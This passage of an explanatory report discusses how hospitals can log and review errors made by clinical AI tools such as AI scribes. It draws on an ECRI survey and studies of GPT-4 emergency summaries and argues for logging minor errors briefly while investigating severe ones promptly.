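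ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. With so many respondents unsure, voluntary reports may miss errors, because people can't report errors they don't recognize.

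Fear of blame keeps other errors out of the reports. ECRI includes both unreported harm and a culture of blame in its top ten safety concerns for 2026. ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, says in 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment professionals, that early warning signs can go unnoticed when staff don't feel safe reporting them.

### Whether to log small errors

A reporting system can collect only serious errors or ask for all of them. The argument for starting with the serious ones is that investigators have limited time. In Kornblith (2025), *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4 contained invented content and 47% left out something relevant. But the average potential for harm was only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors across GPT-4 and an older model could have caused permanent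 harm or worse. If every error had gone into the same queue, investigators could easily have overlooked those three.

The argument for logging every error is that the same fault can produce both harmless and dangerous ones. A scribe that drops "no" from "no pets at home" does no harm, but it could just as easily drop "null" from a test result. If staff report only dangerous errors, they lose the chance to fix the fault before it causes harm.

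Changes in a model also show up much sooner in its minor errors. Suppose a model makes a minor error in 5% of its letters and a severe one in 1 of every 10,000, and an update doubles both rates. Detecting a doubling with reasonable confidence takes about as many letters as would normally contain ten errors, which is about 200 letters for minor errors and 100,000 for severe ones.

This works only if the rates of small and severe errors rise and fall together. Wang tried to predict severe errors from milder ones and failed, which shows that counting small errors isn't a way to estimate how many severe ones there are. A sudden increase in small errors is still a good reason to look for severe ones, but a low count doesn't show that a system is safe.

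Staff may stop logging errors if it takes too much time. In a two-month pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes but evaluated only 356 of them (4.7%). They recorded each error's type and rated the harm it could have done if left uncorrected, from 0 to 5. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of discharge documents, has the treating physician list every error in every document, in seven categories. That is practical in a study, but in a busy clinic, checking a random sample of notes would give a more accurate error rate than asking staff to report whatever they happen to notice.

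A hospital can combine the two approaches by logging all errors briefly and investigating only some of them. Each entry could include the wrong text, the right text, the type of detail, the potential severity and who caught the error. Staff would investigate any error with the highest potential severity on the same day, even if someone caught it in time. They would review the minor ones monthly for dropped negations, swapped drug names and other slips that could be dangerous in another sentence.
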